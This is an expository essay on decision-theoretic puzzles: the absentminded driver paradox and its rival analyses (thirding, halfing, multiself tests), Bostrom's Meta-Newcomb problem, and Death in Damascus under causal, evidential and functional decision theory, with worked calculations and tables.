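The converse of Proposition 3 is false, because a plan can pass the test without being the best. This can happen even without absentmindedness. The penalty taker forgets her first pick before she makes the second. Suppose she never scores if her picks differ, and scores more often by going right twice than by going left twice. "Left, then left" passes the test, because she would never score if she changed only one pick. Piccione and Rubinstein give a similar example.

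Aumann and colleagues have an absentminded one. A highway has three intersections that the driver cannot tell apart. Exiting at the first pays 7, at the second 0 and at the third 22, and driving past all three pays 2. If he continues with probability p at each, his expected payoff beforehand is

7(1 − p) + 22p²(1 − p) + 2p³ = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³.

The best plan is to exit at every intersection, which yields a payoff of 7. This plan passes the test, because a driver who always exits is certain that he is at the first intersection, and if he continued just this once, he would exit at the second and get 0.

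The slope of the expected payoff is −7 + 44p − 60p², which is zero at p = 7/30 and at p = 1/2. At either value, a driver is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so both plans pass. At p = 1/2, he always reaches the first intersection, reaches the second with probability 1/2 and reaches the third with probability 1/4, so thirding gives them probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Exiting is worth (4 × 7 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 22)/7 = 50/7. Continuing is worth 6 from the first intersection, 12 from the second and 2 from the third, which also averages to (4 × 6 + 2 × 12 + 1 × 2)/7 = 50/7.

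| p | Expected payoff beforehand | Expected payoff at an intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7/30 | about 6.31 | about 6.37 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 50/7, or about 7.14 |

Strangely, the middle plan passes the test even though a small change in either direction would improve it. The test depends only on the slope, which is zero at a local minimum as well as at a local maximum.

The last row is more troubling, because from inside the problem, continuing half the time seems to be worth more than the best plan. Aumann and colleagues argue that the driver still does not switch because he cannot coordinate with himself once he is on the road. Being absentminded, he can do so only at the planning stage, where he chooses p = 0. The blogger dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, finds this ad hoc, since even separate people often settle on the equilibrium that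 is best for them, and here the two selves reason identically.

A simpler answer is that a driver who arrives planning to exit is sure he is at the first intersection, and switching to p = 1/2 from there is worth 6.5, which is less than 7. The figure of 50/7 applies to a driver who already continues half the time. It is that high because it is an average over visits, so a trip that reaches the third intersection counts three times. JBlack, a commenter on dadadarren's post, points out that maximising this average would be right if a different driver made each decision and each collected the payoff separately.

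This answer works for a driver who remembers his plan. A driver who has forgotten it and has only the test faces three acceptable values of p, and he can choose among them only by repeating the calculation he made in the bar. dadadarren objects that the payoffs at the intersection then don't affect the choice, since the best plan always passes the test and is always the one chosen. Wei Dai likewise asks why the driver should not just recompute the best plan at each intersection and follow it. Aumann and colleagues never argue against this option, and their test adds little to it as a guide to action. The test is more useful as a defence against the charge of inconsistency, because it shows that a driver who can randomise, and who weighs his action at the current intersection by thirding, has no reason to depart from his plan.

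### Two agents in place of one driver

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that the paradox comes from a badly drawn decision tree. He holds that decision problems can and should be formulated so that no course of events passes through the same information set twice, and that this follows from classical decision theory. He replaces the driver with two agents who share his payoffs. Chance decides, with even odds, which agent acts first, and an agent who has to act does not know whether the other already has. There is no planning stage, and each agent takes the other's behaviour as given.

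In this game, thirding follows from ordinary conditional probability. Suppose the other agent continues with probability p. An agent gets to act if he is first, which has probability 1/2, or if he is second and the other continued, which has probability p/2. When he learns that he must act, his probability of being first is therefore (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + p/2) = 1/(1 + p), the same α that the driver gets by counting visits. The comparison between exiting and continuing is then the same as in the multiself test.

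The agents' shared expected payoffs, averaged over who goes first, are:

| | Agent B exits | Agent B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A exits | 0 | 2 |
| Agent A continues | 2 | 1 |

If both continue with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing alone, and their expected payoff is 4/3. This is the only equilibrium in which they behave alike, and it matches the driver's best plan. But the game has other equilibria. In one of them, A always exits and B always continues, so they get 0 when A goes first and 4 when B does, for an average of 2.

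Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the driver cannot achieve a payoff of 2 in the original problem, because he would have to behave differently at two intersections that look the same to him. The two agents can achieve it because each keeps the same identity throughout the game, so A can be the one who exits. Gilboa's result therefore depends on considering only symmetric equilibria. The equilibria are restricted in this way because the agents stand for a single person, a fact the two-agent game no longer represents.

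Piccione and Rubinstein also doubt that anyone would see the drive as involving two selves who are equally likely to go first and who each treat the other as beyond their influence. They object that describing the driver as separate agents rules out, by definition, the possibility that he controls what he does at a later intersection. Gilboa's tree is a consistent way to model a driver who lacks this control, but it cannot show that every driver lacks it.

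### What a later self will believe

Battigalli proposes constrained time consistency, a view between full control of the future and none. A player who reconsiders at an information set may change her action there, but only this time. She may also change what she will do at information sets that her original plan would never have reached. She must expect to follow the original plan everywhere else, because a later self who sees no sign of a departure will assume that there was none.

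In his example, a player can end the game at once for 3 or play on. If she plays on, she sees a random move, l or r with equal odds, and can then stop for 2 or go further. If she goes further, she forgets the move and has to choose left or right. Left earns her 5 after l, right earns her 6 after r, and a wrong choice earns her nothing. Her best plan is to play on, stop after l, go further after r, and then choose right, for an average of 4. By Piccione and Rubinstein's standard, no plan in this game is time consistent. The best plan fails because after l she would rather go further and choose left.

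Battigalli imagines two teammates, one of whom sees the random move while the other makes the final choice. After l, the first teammate cannot report what she saw. If she continues, her partner will infer that the move was r and choose right, so she should stop, as planned.

Battigalli proves that every ex ante optimal strategy is constrained time consistent. The converse is false here too, because the player may instead plan to go further after l, stop after r and choose left, which yields 3.5 on average. After r she would like to go further and choose right, but her later self would choose left and get nothing, so she keeps to the inferior plan.

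Every plan that passes Battigalli's test also passes the modified multiself test, but his is sometimes stricter. Suppose a player plans to end a game at once, although a better plan would have her play on. If she plays on anyway, her later self reaches a point that the original plan excluded, so she knows the plan was dropped. Under Battigalli's test, the first self can count on her later self to work out which better plan has replaced it. Under the multiself test, she may fear that her later self will guess wrong. The driver's problem has only one information set, and every plan reaches it, so the two tests agree and both select p = 2/3.

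Piccione and Rubinstein agree that this standard suits a team whose members cannot communicate well, but do not think it fits every forgetful agent.

In *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*, Joseph Halpern lets the driver control his later visits but allows him to replan only the first time he reaches an information set. The driver believes, when he replans, that this is his first visit. His probability α of being at the first intersection is therefore 1, and his best plan there is the one he made at the bar, which is to continue with probability 2/3. Halpern shows that under this rule optimality and time consistency coincide for a class of problems that includes the driver's.

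Piccione and Rubinstein find the belief hard to justify. One possible reading is that the driver notices that he wants to change his plan and infers that he must be at the first intersection, since he would have made any change at the first opportunity. But then he should also draw an inference when he does not want to change it, and in that case he has no reason to rule out the second intersection. If instead something ensures that he reconsiders only once, he can infer where he is from the fact that he is reconsidering, but he does not have that information in the original story.

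Halpern's paper also proposes a formal language for describing what an agent knows about the strategy it is using. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only attempt in the symposium to add what they think the standard model lacks.

### A driver who can replace his own program

In *More Absentmindedness*, Barton Lipman objects to the search for a single correct model of how a forgetful agent sees its situation. He describes another approach, in which the driver assumes that the strategy he picks now will apply at this intersection and any later one. Under this assumption, he exits with probability 5/9. Piccione and Rubinstein fully agree with Lipman's objection. They say that theorists can at most clarify the logic of the different ways of analysing such a problem, and that rival assumptions resolve the paradox by removing a real ambiguity.

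In Piccione and Rubinstein's story, the driver may accept a program or replace it. A new program keeps running at any later intersection, so the story gives him the lasting control that Aumann and colleagues say he lacks. If the new program ran for only one visit, then by the multiself calculation he would gain nothing by replacing a program that continues with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that the only program that passes their test would fail other tests that are easy to devise.

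The story rests on the intuition that a rational driver should always accept a rational program's answer, but the arithmetic does not support it. Suppose the program always returns 2/3 and the replacement on offer always continues with probability 1/3. A driver who never replaces the program averages 4/3. Another driver makes 1,600 trips and replaces it at random a quarter of the time at each intersection. On 400 trips he replaces it at the first intersection, and these average 1. On the other 1,200 he keeps it, exits 400 times with a payoff of 0, and reaches the second intersection 800 times. There he replaces it 200 times, for an average of 3, and keeps it 600 times, for an average of 2. His total is 400 + 600 + 1,200 = 2,200, or 11/8 per trip, which is more than 4/3.

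He gains because an erased program stays erased, so what he does at the second intersection depends on what he typed at the first. The machine therefore carries a little information forward, although Piccione and Rubinstein's rules do not allow the driver any outside aid to memory. The machine gives him a different decision problem, in which the best plan is to replace the program a quarter of the time. Proposition 3 applies to this plan too. At each intersection, with the other visit held fixed, keeping the program and replacing it are both worth 5/3.

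## What the game is worth once it has begun: Grove and Halpern, 1997

A driver who continues with probability 2/3 values his trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 when he comes to an intersection. The two values differ even if he never considers changing his plan, so the difference does not depend on the dispute over what he can control. Grove and Halpern (1997) call it the expectation paradox in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*.

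The higher figure is an average over the two places where he might be. The plan is worth 4/3 at the first intersection, as it was in the bar, and 2 at the second. Thirding gives him a probability of 3/5 of being at the first, so he expects 3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 8/5.

Piccione and Rubinstein quote Grove and Halpern's illustration of why this seems odd. In the bar, the driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip. At the first intersection, he would reject the same offer, even though he had been certain he would get there.

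The value rises because longer trips pay more on average. Trips that end at the first exit include one intersection and pay 0. All the others include two and pay an average of 2. Thirding weights each trip by the number of intersections it includes, so the longer trips get more weight than they had when the driver was in the bar. If the first exit paid more than 2, reaching an intersection would lower the value of the trip.

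### Pairs of outcome and intersection

On the road, the driver does not know where he will end up or which intersection he is at. Grove and Halpern therefore begin their remedy by assigning probabilities to pairs, each made up of a final outcome and a decision point on the way to it. The driver has five such pairs: disaster with the first intersection, home with either intersection, and the motel with either intersection. Disaster is not paired with the second intersection because a driver who ends up in the disastrous area never reaches it.

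The next step is to turn the probabilities of the outcomes, which are 3/9 for disaster, 2/9 for home and 4/9 for the motel, into probabilities of pairs. Grove and Halpern compare two methods, halfing and thirding. Halfing divides each outcome's probability equally among its pairs. Thirding gives every pair the full probability of its outcome, then scales the results to add up to 1. Before scaling, the numbers for the driver's five pairs add up to 15/9, the expected number of intersections he visits.

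| Outcome and intersection | Halfing | Thirding | Payoff of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster, first | 3/9 | 3/15 | 0 |
| Home, first | 1/9 | 2/15 | 4 |
| Home, second | 1/9 | 2/15 | 4 |
| Motel, first | 2/9 | 4/15 | 1 |
| Motel, second | 2/9 | 4/15 | 1 |

Calculating an expected value also requires a utility for each pair, but the rules of the game give utilities only for outcomes. The obvious choice is to give each pair the payoff of its outcome. With halfing, the value at an intersection is then 2/9 × 4 + 4/9 × 1 = 4/3, the same as in the bar. The two values would match for any other plan too, because the probabilities of an outcome's pairs add up to the probability it had at the start, even if the driver divides it unequally among them.

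With thirding, the same utilities give 4/15 × 4 + 8/15 × 1 = 8/5. Over 900 trips, the driver receives a total of 1,200, or 4/3 per trip. Thirding instead averages over his 1,500 visits to intersections and counts the whole payoff of the trip at each visit. Trips that end at home or at the motel include two visits, so their payoffs are counted twice, and the total becomes 2,400, or 8/5 per visit.

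One could instead split each payoff between the visits on its trip. A visit would then be worth 1,200/1,500 = 4/5 on average, and since the driver expects to make 5/3 visits, the trip would again be worth 4/3. So thirding alone does not imply that the game becomes more valuable; one must also count each payoff in full at every visit.

Grove and Halpern conclude that when a player is absentminded, the value of a game partway through is not well defined without additional assumptions. Under some reasonable assumptions, they argue, no time inconsistency arises. Other assumptions justify Piccione and Rubinstein's calculations, but the result no longer looks paradoxical once those assumptions are explicit. Piccione and Rubinstein reply only that Grove and Halpern compare only the values of a fixed strategy. This is true, so agreement about a plan's value need not settle whether to keep it.

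Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, later studied the two measures in a more general setting and showed that they agree exactly when every course of events with positive probability passes through the information set the same number of times. Halpern attributes the difficulty to the agent not knowing what time it is, which can happen even to someone who has forgotten nothing.

### What each measure costs

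Halfing keeps the value of the trip constant, but it changes the driver's probability of exiting at the first intersection. In the table, the pairs with the first intersection have a total probability of 6/9, of which disaster accounts for 3/9. Given that he is at the first intersection, the driver should therefore think he has a 1/2 chance of exiting, which is strange because he is about to toss a coin that tells him to exit with probability 1/3. The probabilities differ because halfing assigns all the weight of a trip that ends at the first exit to the first intersection, but only half the weight of a longer trip.

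In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) accepts this consequence. He argues that the driver has no information about how the coin lands, so the driver's overall probability for each result should match the coin's known bias. Thirding violates this requirement because it lowers the probability of leaving at the first exit from 1/3 to 1/5.

| Probability of leaving at the first exit | Halfing | Thirding |
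|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Supposing he is at the first intersection | 1/2 | 1/3 |

So neither measure follows the coin in both rows, and the choice between them is partly a choice of where to depart from it.

Halpern gives the halfer some help with the second row. He distinguishes an event's probability on the supposition that it is now a certain time from its probability after one learns that it is that time. Suppose a road sign sometimes tells the driver he is at the first intersection. When he reads it, he is in an information set that no trip visits twice, so each outcome keeps the probability it had in the bar, and he expects to exit with probability 1/3. The figure of 1/2 applies only when there is no sign and he merely supposes that he is there. A halfer can therefore use the coin's true odds whenever he knows where he is. But he has to give up the ordinary idea that,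 after learning a fact, one should have the same probabilities one already had on the supposition that it was true.

The answer 1/2 would be exactly right if a hitchhiker knew in advance how the coins would land, picked at random one of the intersections that the trip would include, and spoke to the driver only there. A remark at the first intersection would then be evidence that the driver will exit there, because the hitchhiker always speaks there on trips that end there, but only half the time on longer trips. The original story has no such hitchhiker, and the driver considers his position at every intersection he reaches. Halfing therefore seems to answer a different question, though this does not refute Schwarz's argument from the coin's bias.

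Schwarz also objects to how thirding values the plan of tossing a fair coin. The plan is worth 5/4 in the bar, but by thirding it is worth 5/3 on the road. He suggests that a dealer could therefore make a sure profit by buying the driver's coin before the trip and selling it back during it. But if the driver would buy the coin back at any intersection, not having it tells him he is at the first. There, thirding and halfing both value the plan at 5/4, so the dealer earns nothing.

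Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, derive thirding much as Piccione and Rubinstein did, by modelling a driver who is also uncertain about the time. They add that he learns something at an intersection, even though he knew he would see one. He can rule out that he took the first exit some time ago and is already on the bad road.

Milano and Perea then choose the p that maximizes the trip's value at an intersection, (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). The maximum is about 1.67, at a p of about 0.53. They argue that only this choice protects the driver from a series of bets on which he is sure to lose. As a plan for the drive, however, it does worse than the original, with an average payoff per trip of about 1.28 instead of 1.33.

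For example, if the driver uses a fair coin (p = 1/2) over 900 trips, he spends 225 nights at home and 225 at the motel. He collects 1,125, which is 75 less than with p = 2/3, but he also visits only 1,350 intersections instead of 1,500. If each visit counts the whole payoff of its trip, the average per visit rises from 1.6 to 1.67, because the number of visits falls by a larger proportion than the total payoff.

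Halfing avoids this problem, as Schwarz points out. If the driver lets his probabilities change with the plan he is considering, each p has the value 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3. The earlier review that moved a halfer from 2/3 to 5/12 used the halfing probability of being at the first intersection but kept the coin's own odds there. This combination values the original plan at 2/3 × 4/3 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/9, which matches neither of Grove and Halpern's figures.

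### The forgetful passenger

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann and colleagues separate the question of value from the question of control by describing a passenger who cannot influence the car. The car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections, so it reaches the end of the highway with probability 1/4. The passenger cannot tell the intersections apart and forgets having passed one. At an intersection, he assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first and 1/3 to being at the second, so his probability that the car will reach the end is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

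Someone now offers him, at the start and again at each intersection, a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end. At the start, the ticket is worth $25, so he loses $5 on average by buying it. At an intersection, it seems to be worth $33⅓, so buying it seems to gain him $3⅓ on average. He knows he will reach the first intersection and buy a ticket there, so it is puzzling that he should not buy the same ticket at the start.

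A passenger who buys at every intersection has the following results:

| The car leaves at | Probability | Tickets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first exit | 1/2 | 1 | −$30 |
| The second exit | 1/4 | 2 | −$60 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 2 | $140 |

He gains $5 on average by buying a ticket at every intersection he reaches. The ticket at the first intersection loses $5, as one bought at the start would. The ticket at the second gains $20, and he gets to buy it half the time. He would like to buy only the second ticket, but he cannot tell which one he is buying.

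This agrees with the plan he would make at the start, which is to buy at every intersection but not before reaching one. Aumann and colleagues note that buying at the current intersection is the better choice whatever he does at the other. They also use the example to support thirding. At a price of $33⅓, buying at every intersection breaks even, and a passenger at an intersection who considers that price fair must assign a probability of 2/3 to being at the first one.

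The argument depends on his buying a separate ticket at each visit. Halpern recalls that he and Grove examined this point in detail for the driver, and he lists the alternatives in his later paper. A bet may pay at every visit, pay only once per trip, or be offered at only one visit. If the passenger ends every trip with exactly one ticket, its fair price is $25, which is also its value at an intersection under halfing. A passenger can agree to both prices without changing his mind if he knows how many tickets he will hold.

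Halfing does not always keep values constant, however. Aumann and colleagues give a second example, without absentmindedness, in which the probability of winning is 1/3 at the start and 1/2 at either of two information sets. In a simple case with these numbers, chance sends the passenger, with equal probability, to a red room, to a blue room, or to both in turn, and he wins if he visits both. By the time he enters a second room, he has forgotten the first. Whichever colour he sees, two of the three routes remain possible, so his probability of winning rises to 1/2. He never enters the same information set twice, so halfing and thirding agree. A fair ticket costs $33⅓ before he sets out and $50 in any room he enters. Halfing removes the change in value caused by repeated visits to one information set, but not every change caused by forgetting.

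### An offer to end the trip

A ticket doesn't affect where the car goes, but a driver who sells his trip ends it, which makes it harder to read 8/5 as a price. Suppose someone at each intersection offers the driver 1.5 to stop there. If he refuses, he tosses his coin as planned and continues with probability 2/3. The offer is more than the 4/3 the trip is worth when judged from the bar, but less than the 8/5 it seems to be worth when judged from an intersection.

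A driver who always refuses has a probability of 3/5 of being at the first intersection. Refusing is worth 1.6 to him and accepting 1.5, so he has no reason to change. He averages 4/3 per trip.

A driver who always accepts gets 1.5 on every trip. He never gets past the first intersection, so he is sure he is there whenever he hears the offer. If he refused just this once, he would reach the second intersection with probability 2/3 and accept 1.5 there, so refusing would be worth 1. Even if he could resolve to refuse from now on, he would expect only 4/3, so he too has no reason to change.

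Whether the driver habitually accepts or refuses the offer, he has reason to keep doing so, but accepting is the better plan. The value of 8/5 depends on a 2/5 chance of being at the second intersection, which he can reach only by refusing the offer at the first. It is therefore the trip's value to a driver who refuses, and it gives him no reason to adopt that habit.

Suppose he accepts with probability a at each intersection. His expected payoff, as judged in the bar, is

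4/3 − a/6 + a²/3.

If he accepts one time in ten, he gets 1.32, less than the 4/3 he gets by always refusing. The payoff is lowest at a = 1/4, returns to 4/3 at a = 1/2 and reaches 1.5 at a = 1. A driver who refuses by habit and considers only the present visit sees that accepting occasionally would lower his payoff, but not that accepting every time would raise it.

The same formula applies if the driver always accepts but the offer comes only with probability a at each intersection. For offers of any size, he does equally well by accepting or refusing when the price is 4(2 − a)/(5 − 2a). This price is close to 8/5 if offers are very rare, because the chance of a second offer on the same trip is negligible. It is 3/2 if he gets an offer at half the intersections and 4/3 if he gets one at every intersection. The driver can calculate these prices before he leaves the bar.

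## Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb problem, 2001

*The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom, 2001), a two-page paper, describes a chooser who does not know whether another agent, Predictor, has already made his choice. This differs from the absentminded driver, who does not know whether he has already made the choice he faces. As in Newcomb's problem, box A contains $1,000, box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the chooser can take box B alone or both boxes. Predictor, who has an excellent record of forecasting her choices, decides what goes into B. He may have already done so based on a forecast, as in Newcomb's problem, or he may be waiting to see her choice, after which he will put the million in B if and only if she takes B alone. In cases like hers, he moves first about half the time.

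| | Predictor moved, B is full | Predictor moved, B is empty | Predictor moves later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

So far, even CDT can handle this easily. If Predictor is still waiting, taking one box causes the million to appear and leaves her $999,000 better off. If he has already moved, taking one box costs her $1,000. At even odds, taking one box is better by $499,000 on average.

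Bostrom then adds a Metapredictor, who has an excellent record of predicting both Predictor's choices and the chooser's. He tells her that either she will take both boxes and Predictor will move after she chooses, or she will take only box B and Predictor has already moved.

Bostrom's "naïve non-causal decision theorist" finds this no harder than Newcomb's problem, and she takes only box B and gets a million dollars. EDT recommends the same choice. If she takes both boxes, Predictor will see this and leave B empty, so she gets exactly $1,000. If she takes only B, he has already made a forecast, so her expected payoff is the same as a one-boxer's in Newcomb's problem. EDT therefore favours taking one box as long as he is right more than 0.1% of the time, compared with 50.05% in Newcomb's problem.

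A causal decision theorist has more trouble. If she thinks she will take both boxes, she should believe that Predictor will decide what to put in B after seeing her choice, so she ought to take only B. But if she thinks she will take only B, she should believe that its contents are already settled, so she ought to take both. Bostrom ends the paper with her still reasoning in this circle.

### How sure she has to be

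Bostrom gives no figures for the causal side of the puzzle. The following calculation is not in his paper; it applies the usual causal formula to his boxes. Let c be the chooser's probability that Predictor will move later. Taking one box is then better than taking both by

999,000c − 1,000(1 − c) = 1,000,000c − 1,000 dollars,

which is positive when c is above 0.001. As in Newcomb's problem, it doesn't matter how likely B is to be full if Predictor has already moved.

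Let t be the probability she assigns to taking both boxes. If Metapredictor is never wrong, Predictor moves later if and only if she takes both, so c = t.

| Her probability of taking both boxes | Causal advantage of taking one box |
|---|---|
| 1 | $999,000 |
| 1/2 | $499,000 |
| 0.01 | $9,000 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0 | −$1,000 |

Under CDT, she should therefore take both boxes only if she is more than 99.9% sure that she will take just one, and even then she gains at most $1,000 by doing so.

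The *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013) contains one of the few direct replies to Bostrom. It introduces the puzzle as a case in which EDT seems to win and CDT to lose, but then argues that the puzzle is underspecified, because CDT's recommendation depends on how likely the chooser thinks she is to take each option, and Bostrom does not give these probabilities. This is correct, but the probabilities matter much less than the reply suggests, because CDT initially recommends taking one box unless she starts out almost certain that she will do so.

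The circle also depends on Metapredictor being nearly perfect. Bostrom has him "inform" the chooser of a truth, which suggests that she can be certain of it, but her only stated reason to trust him is his track record. Suppose he is right 99% of the time, whichever choice she makes. Even if she is sure that she will take one box, there is a 1% chance that Predictor is waiting. That is ten times the threshold, so taking one box is still better by $9,000. If she leans towards two boxes, c rises. One-boxing is now ratifiable, meaning that a chooser who expects to do it has no causal reason to switch, so the circle never starts.

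With these prizes, any Metapredictor who errs more than once in a thousand cases makes the problem easy for CDT. The threshold for c is the amount in box A divided by the possible amount in box B. If box A held $500,000, the threshold would be 1/2, and a Metapredictor who is right 99% of the time would be accurate enough to restore the circle.

### Death in Damascus

Philosophers were discussing self-undermining choices long before 2001. The best-known example appeared in a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper that helped found causal decision theory. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) quotes it in full. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him as planned. Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and a person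 dies if and only if the book correctly names the city he is in.

Suppose the man knows all this before he decides. If he expects to go to Aleppo, he should think that the book probably lists Aleppo, so he would be safer in Damascus. If he expects to stay in Damascus, the same reasoning favors Aleppo, so neither choice is ratifiable.

Pruss (2025) gives a version that needs nothing supernatural. A predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two closed boxes he thinks you won't take, and you may take only one. Once you have decided on a box, you have reason to think the money is in the other. The predictor only has to do slightly better than chance, because the two boxes are otherwise equally attractive and even the slightest evidence is enough to make you prefer one. In the Meta-Newcomb problem, the stakes favour one box so heavily that only an almost infallible Metapredictor can reverse that preference.

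The two puzzles also differ under EDT. The man in Damascus can expect to die wherever he goes, and according to the LessWrong entry *Death in Damascus*, an evidential agent would pick the city where it would be more comfortable on its last day. Bostrom's chooser can expect to get rich by one choice but not the other. His puzzle can therefore look like an argument for EDT, while Death in Damascus is mainly a difficulty for CDT.

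### Letting the deliberation run

Defenders of CDT can respond that the circle eventually ends. In work from 1982 onwards, the philosopher Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a process in which an agent's beliefs about what she will do change along with her view of what would be best. In what he called dynamics that "seek the good", she becomes more inclined towards an act only if it looks better than how she currently expects things to turn out. She then updates her beliefs about the world to match her new inclination and compares the acts again, repeating this until neither looks better.

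As Armendt describes it, the man in Damascus ends up thinking that he is equally likely to stay or go and that Death is equally likely to be in either city. In Newcomb's problem, the same process leads to taking both boxes, because becoming more confident that one will take both never makes taking only one look better.

In the Meta-Newcomb problem with a perfect Metapredictor, deliberation stops at t = 0.001, where the chooser is 99.9% sure of taking one box. If she starts at even odds, she sees that taking one box is better by $499,000, and she leans further towards it until the advantage disappears at t = 0.001. If she adjusts her beliefs in large steps, she may overshoot and have to come back, but she will still reach t = 0.001 if the steps shrink over time.

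Skyrms's successors disagree about whether she must reach this equilibrium before she acts. Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person is always at such an equilibrium, and regards the account of how she gets there as a crutch. James Joyce argues that she must use any relevant information that is freely available. Her deliberation keeps supplying such information until she reaches the equilibrium, so she shouldn't act earlier. Armendt thinks both add something CDT does not need. On his view, CDT recommends whatever looks best given her beliefs at the time, and if further thought has drawbacks, she may reasonably stop early and act. He accepts that she may then foresee regretting her choice, which Arntzenius counts against its rationality.

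Armendt adds that the three views differ little in practice. At equilibrium the remaining options are tied, so a person who recognises such a problem can skip the calculation and "just pick".

This advice works well enough in Damascus but is bad for Bostrom's chooser. If she knows that she settles ties with a fair coin, then t is 1/2 and there is no tie, because taking one box is better by $499,000. The options tie only if she has a 99.9% chance of taking one box. Arntzenius's version works better, because she breaks the tie with her equilibrium probabilities. If both predictors are infallible and also foresee how she breaks the tie, a causal decision theorist who deliberates this way averages $999,001, almost as much as an evidential one.

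Metapredictor would find it hard to foresee the result of such a tie-break. Neal discusses how a predictor might cope with unstable choosers in a variant called Newcomb insurance, where the chooser also bets on whether the forecast was right. He expects many participants to favour unstable decision methods, but suggests that the predictor could still succeed by sorting people into categories that tend to choose differently. The variant needs a predictor who is right more than 75% of the time. Sorting people might achieve that, but it seems very unlikely to get Metapredictor to 99.9%.

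### Is a tie the right answer?

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that unstable cases refute CDT. In his Murder Lesion problem, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a good shot, but she knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. She doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion and would hit him, and under CDT she should shoot. Egan finds this irrational, because once she decides to shoot, she should expect to miss.

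Armendt replies that CDT gave Mary that advice before she had decided. Once she is about to shoot, she has new evidence that she would miss, and CDT now recommends not shooting. If she then decides not to shoot, she has evidence that she would hit after all. Armendt attributes Egan's intuition to following Mary's deliberation for only one step. He is right that CDT should use her current beliefs, and this answers Egan's charge that CDT relies on her old ones.

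The equilibrium is still open to an objection, which the LessWrong entry on Death in Damascus says the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put to Joyce in conversation. Suppose that, as part of his decision to stay or flee, the man can buy a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. At equilibrium, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so CDT gives each destination an even chance of survival and values the ticket at $5.50. He therefore buys it, even though he is almost certain that he will die wherever he goes and that the ticket will be worthless.

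The same thing happens to Bostrom's chooser. Suppose again that both predictors are infallible and that she is 99.9% sure she will take one box. If Predictor has already moved, box B must be full. CDT then values taking one box at exactly $1,000,000, and it values taking both at

0.999 × $1,001,000 + 0.001 × $1,000 = $1,000,000.

The agent is supposed to be indifferent between taking one box and taking both, although she is certain that she will leave with $1,000 if she takes both and with a million if she takes one. A causal decision theorist can only repeat the defence of two-boxing in the original problem, so anyone who rejected that defence has no new reason to accept the equilibrium.

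Arif Ahmed raises a related objection by letting the man in Damascus pay a small fee to toss a coin that Death cannot predict. Tossing it would give him a real 50% chance of survival. But if he is undecided between the cities, he already has a 50% chance according to CDT without paying, so CDT recommends against paying. Wolfgang Schwarz, in his post *Dicing with death*, agrees that a causal deliberator would end up undecided between the two cities and certain not to toss the coin. Something other than deliberation must then break the tie.

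Elsewhere, Schwarz says he is not sure what the man should do. He notes that Skyrms sometimes treats being undecided as just having certain probabilities for one's own acts, an approach Ahmed calls "deliberational decision theory". If being undecided is only that, the theory covers what the man should believe about his choice but not what he should choose.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) conclude that CDT and EDT both face fatal counterexamples. They propose functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best results, counting the effects on anyone who has predicted that output. Under this theory, Bostrom's chooser would take one box, because a procedure that outputs one-boxing gets her the million whether Predictor forecasts her choice or watches it.

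### The chooser and the driver

Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, describes the driver's problem in much the same terms as Death in Damascus. Whichever act the driver decides on, he then has a reason to prefer the other. His belief about where he is depends on his disposition, as the Meta-Newcomb chooser's belief about when Predictor moves depends on hers. Both the driver's problem and Meta-Newcomb violate Savage's rule that states of the world must not depend on the act.

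The dependence has a different source in each case. The driver can be at the second intersection only because he continued at the first. The chooser acts once and has forgotten nothing. Whether Predictor is waiting is already settled when she decides, and only Metapredictor's statement connects it with her choice.

For the same reason, she doesn't have to choose between halfing and thirding. She makes exactly one decision whatever happens, so the two rules agree. Bostrom's puzzle involves only an unstable decision. The abstract of *Lost memories and useless coins* describes the driver's puzzle as combining an unstable decision with a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone may be woken more than once and forgets each waking.

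This affects whether a coin can help. The LessWrong entry *Absentminded driver* points out that continuing with probability 2/3 fits the general recipe for Death in Damascus, which is to find a policy that makes all the options look equally good to someone who follows it. But this works only if the driver uses thirding. Schwarz considers a halfer who gets 1 for reaching home and 0 otherwise, and who has decided to toss a fair coin. The halfer gives probability 3/4 to being at the first intersection, so continuing for certain seems to be worth 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, while the coin is worth 1/4. (Schwarz's post gives 1/2 for continuing, but his formula yields 3/8.) He finds that a halfer would rather not have tossed the coin, whatever its bias. A thirder would give the first intersection probability 2/3, so continuing and exiting would both be worth 1/3.

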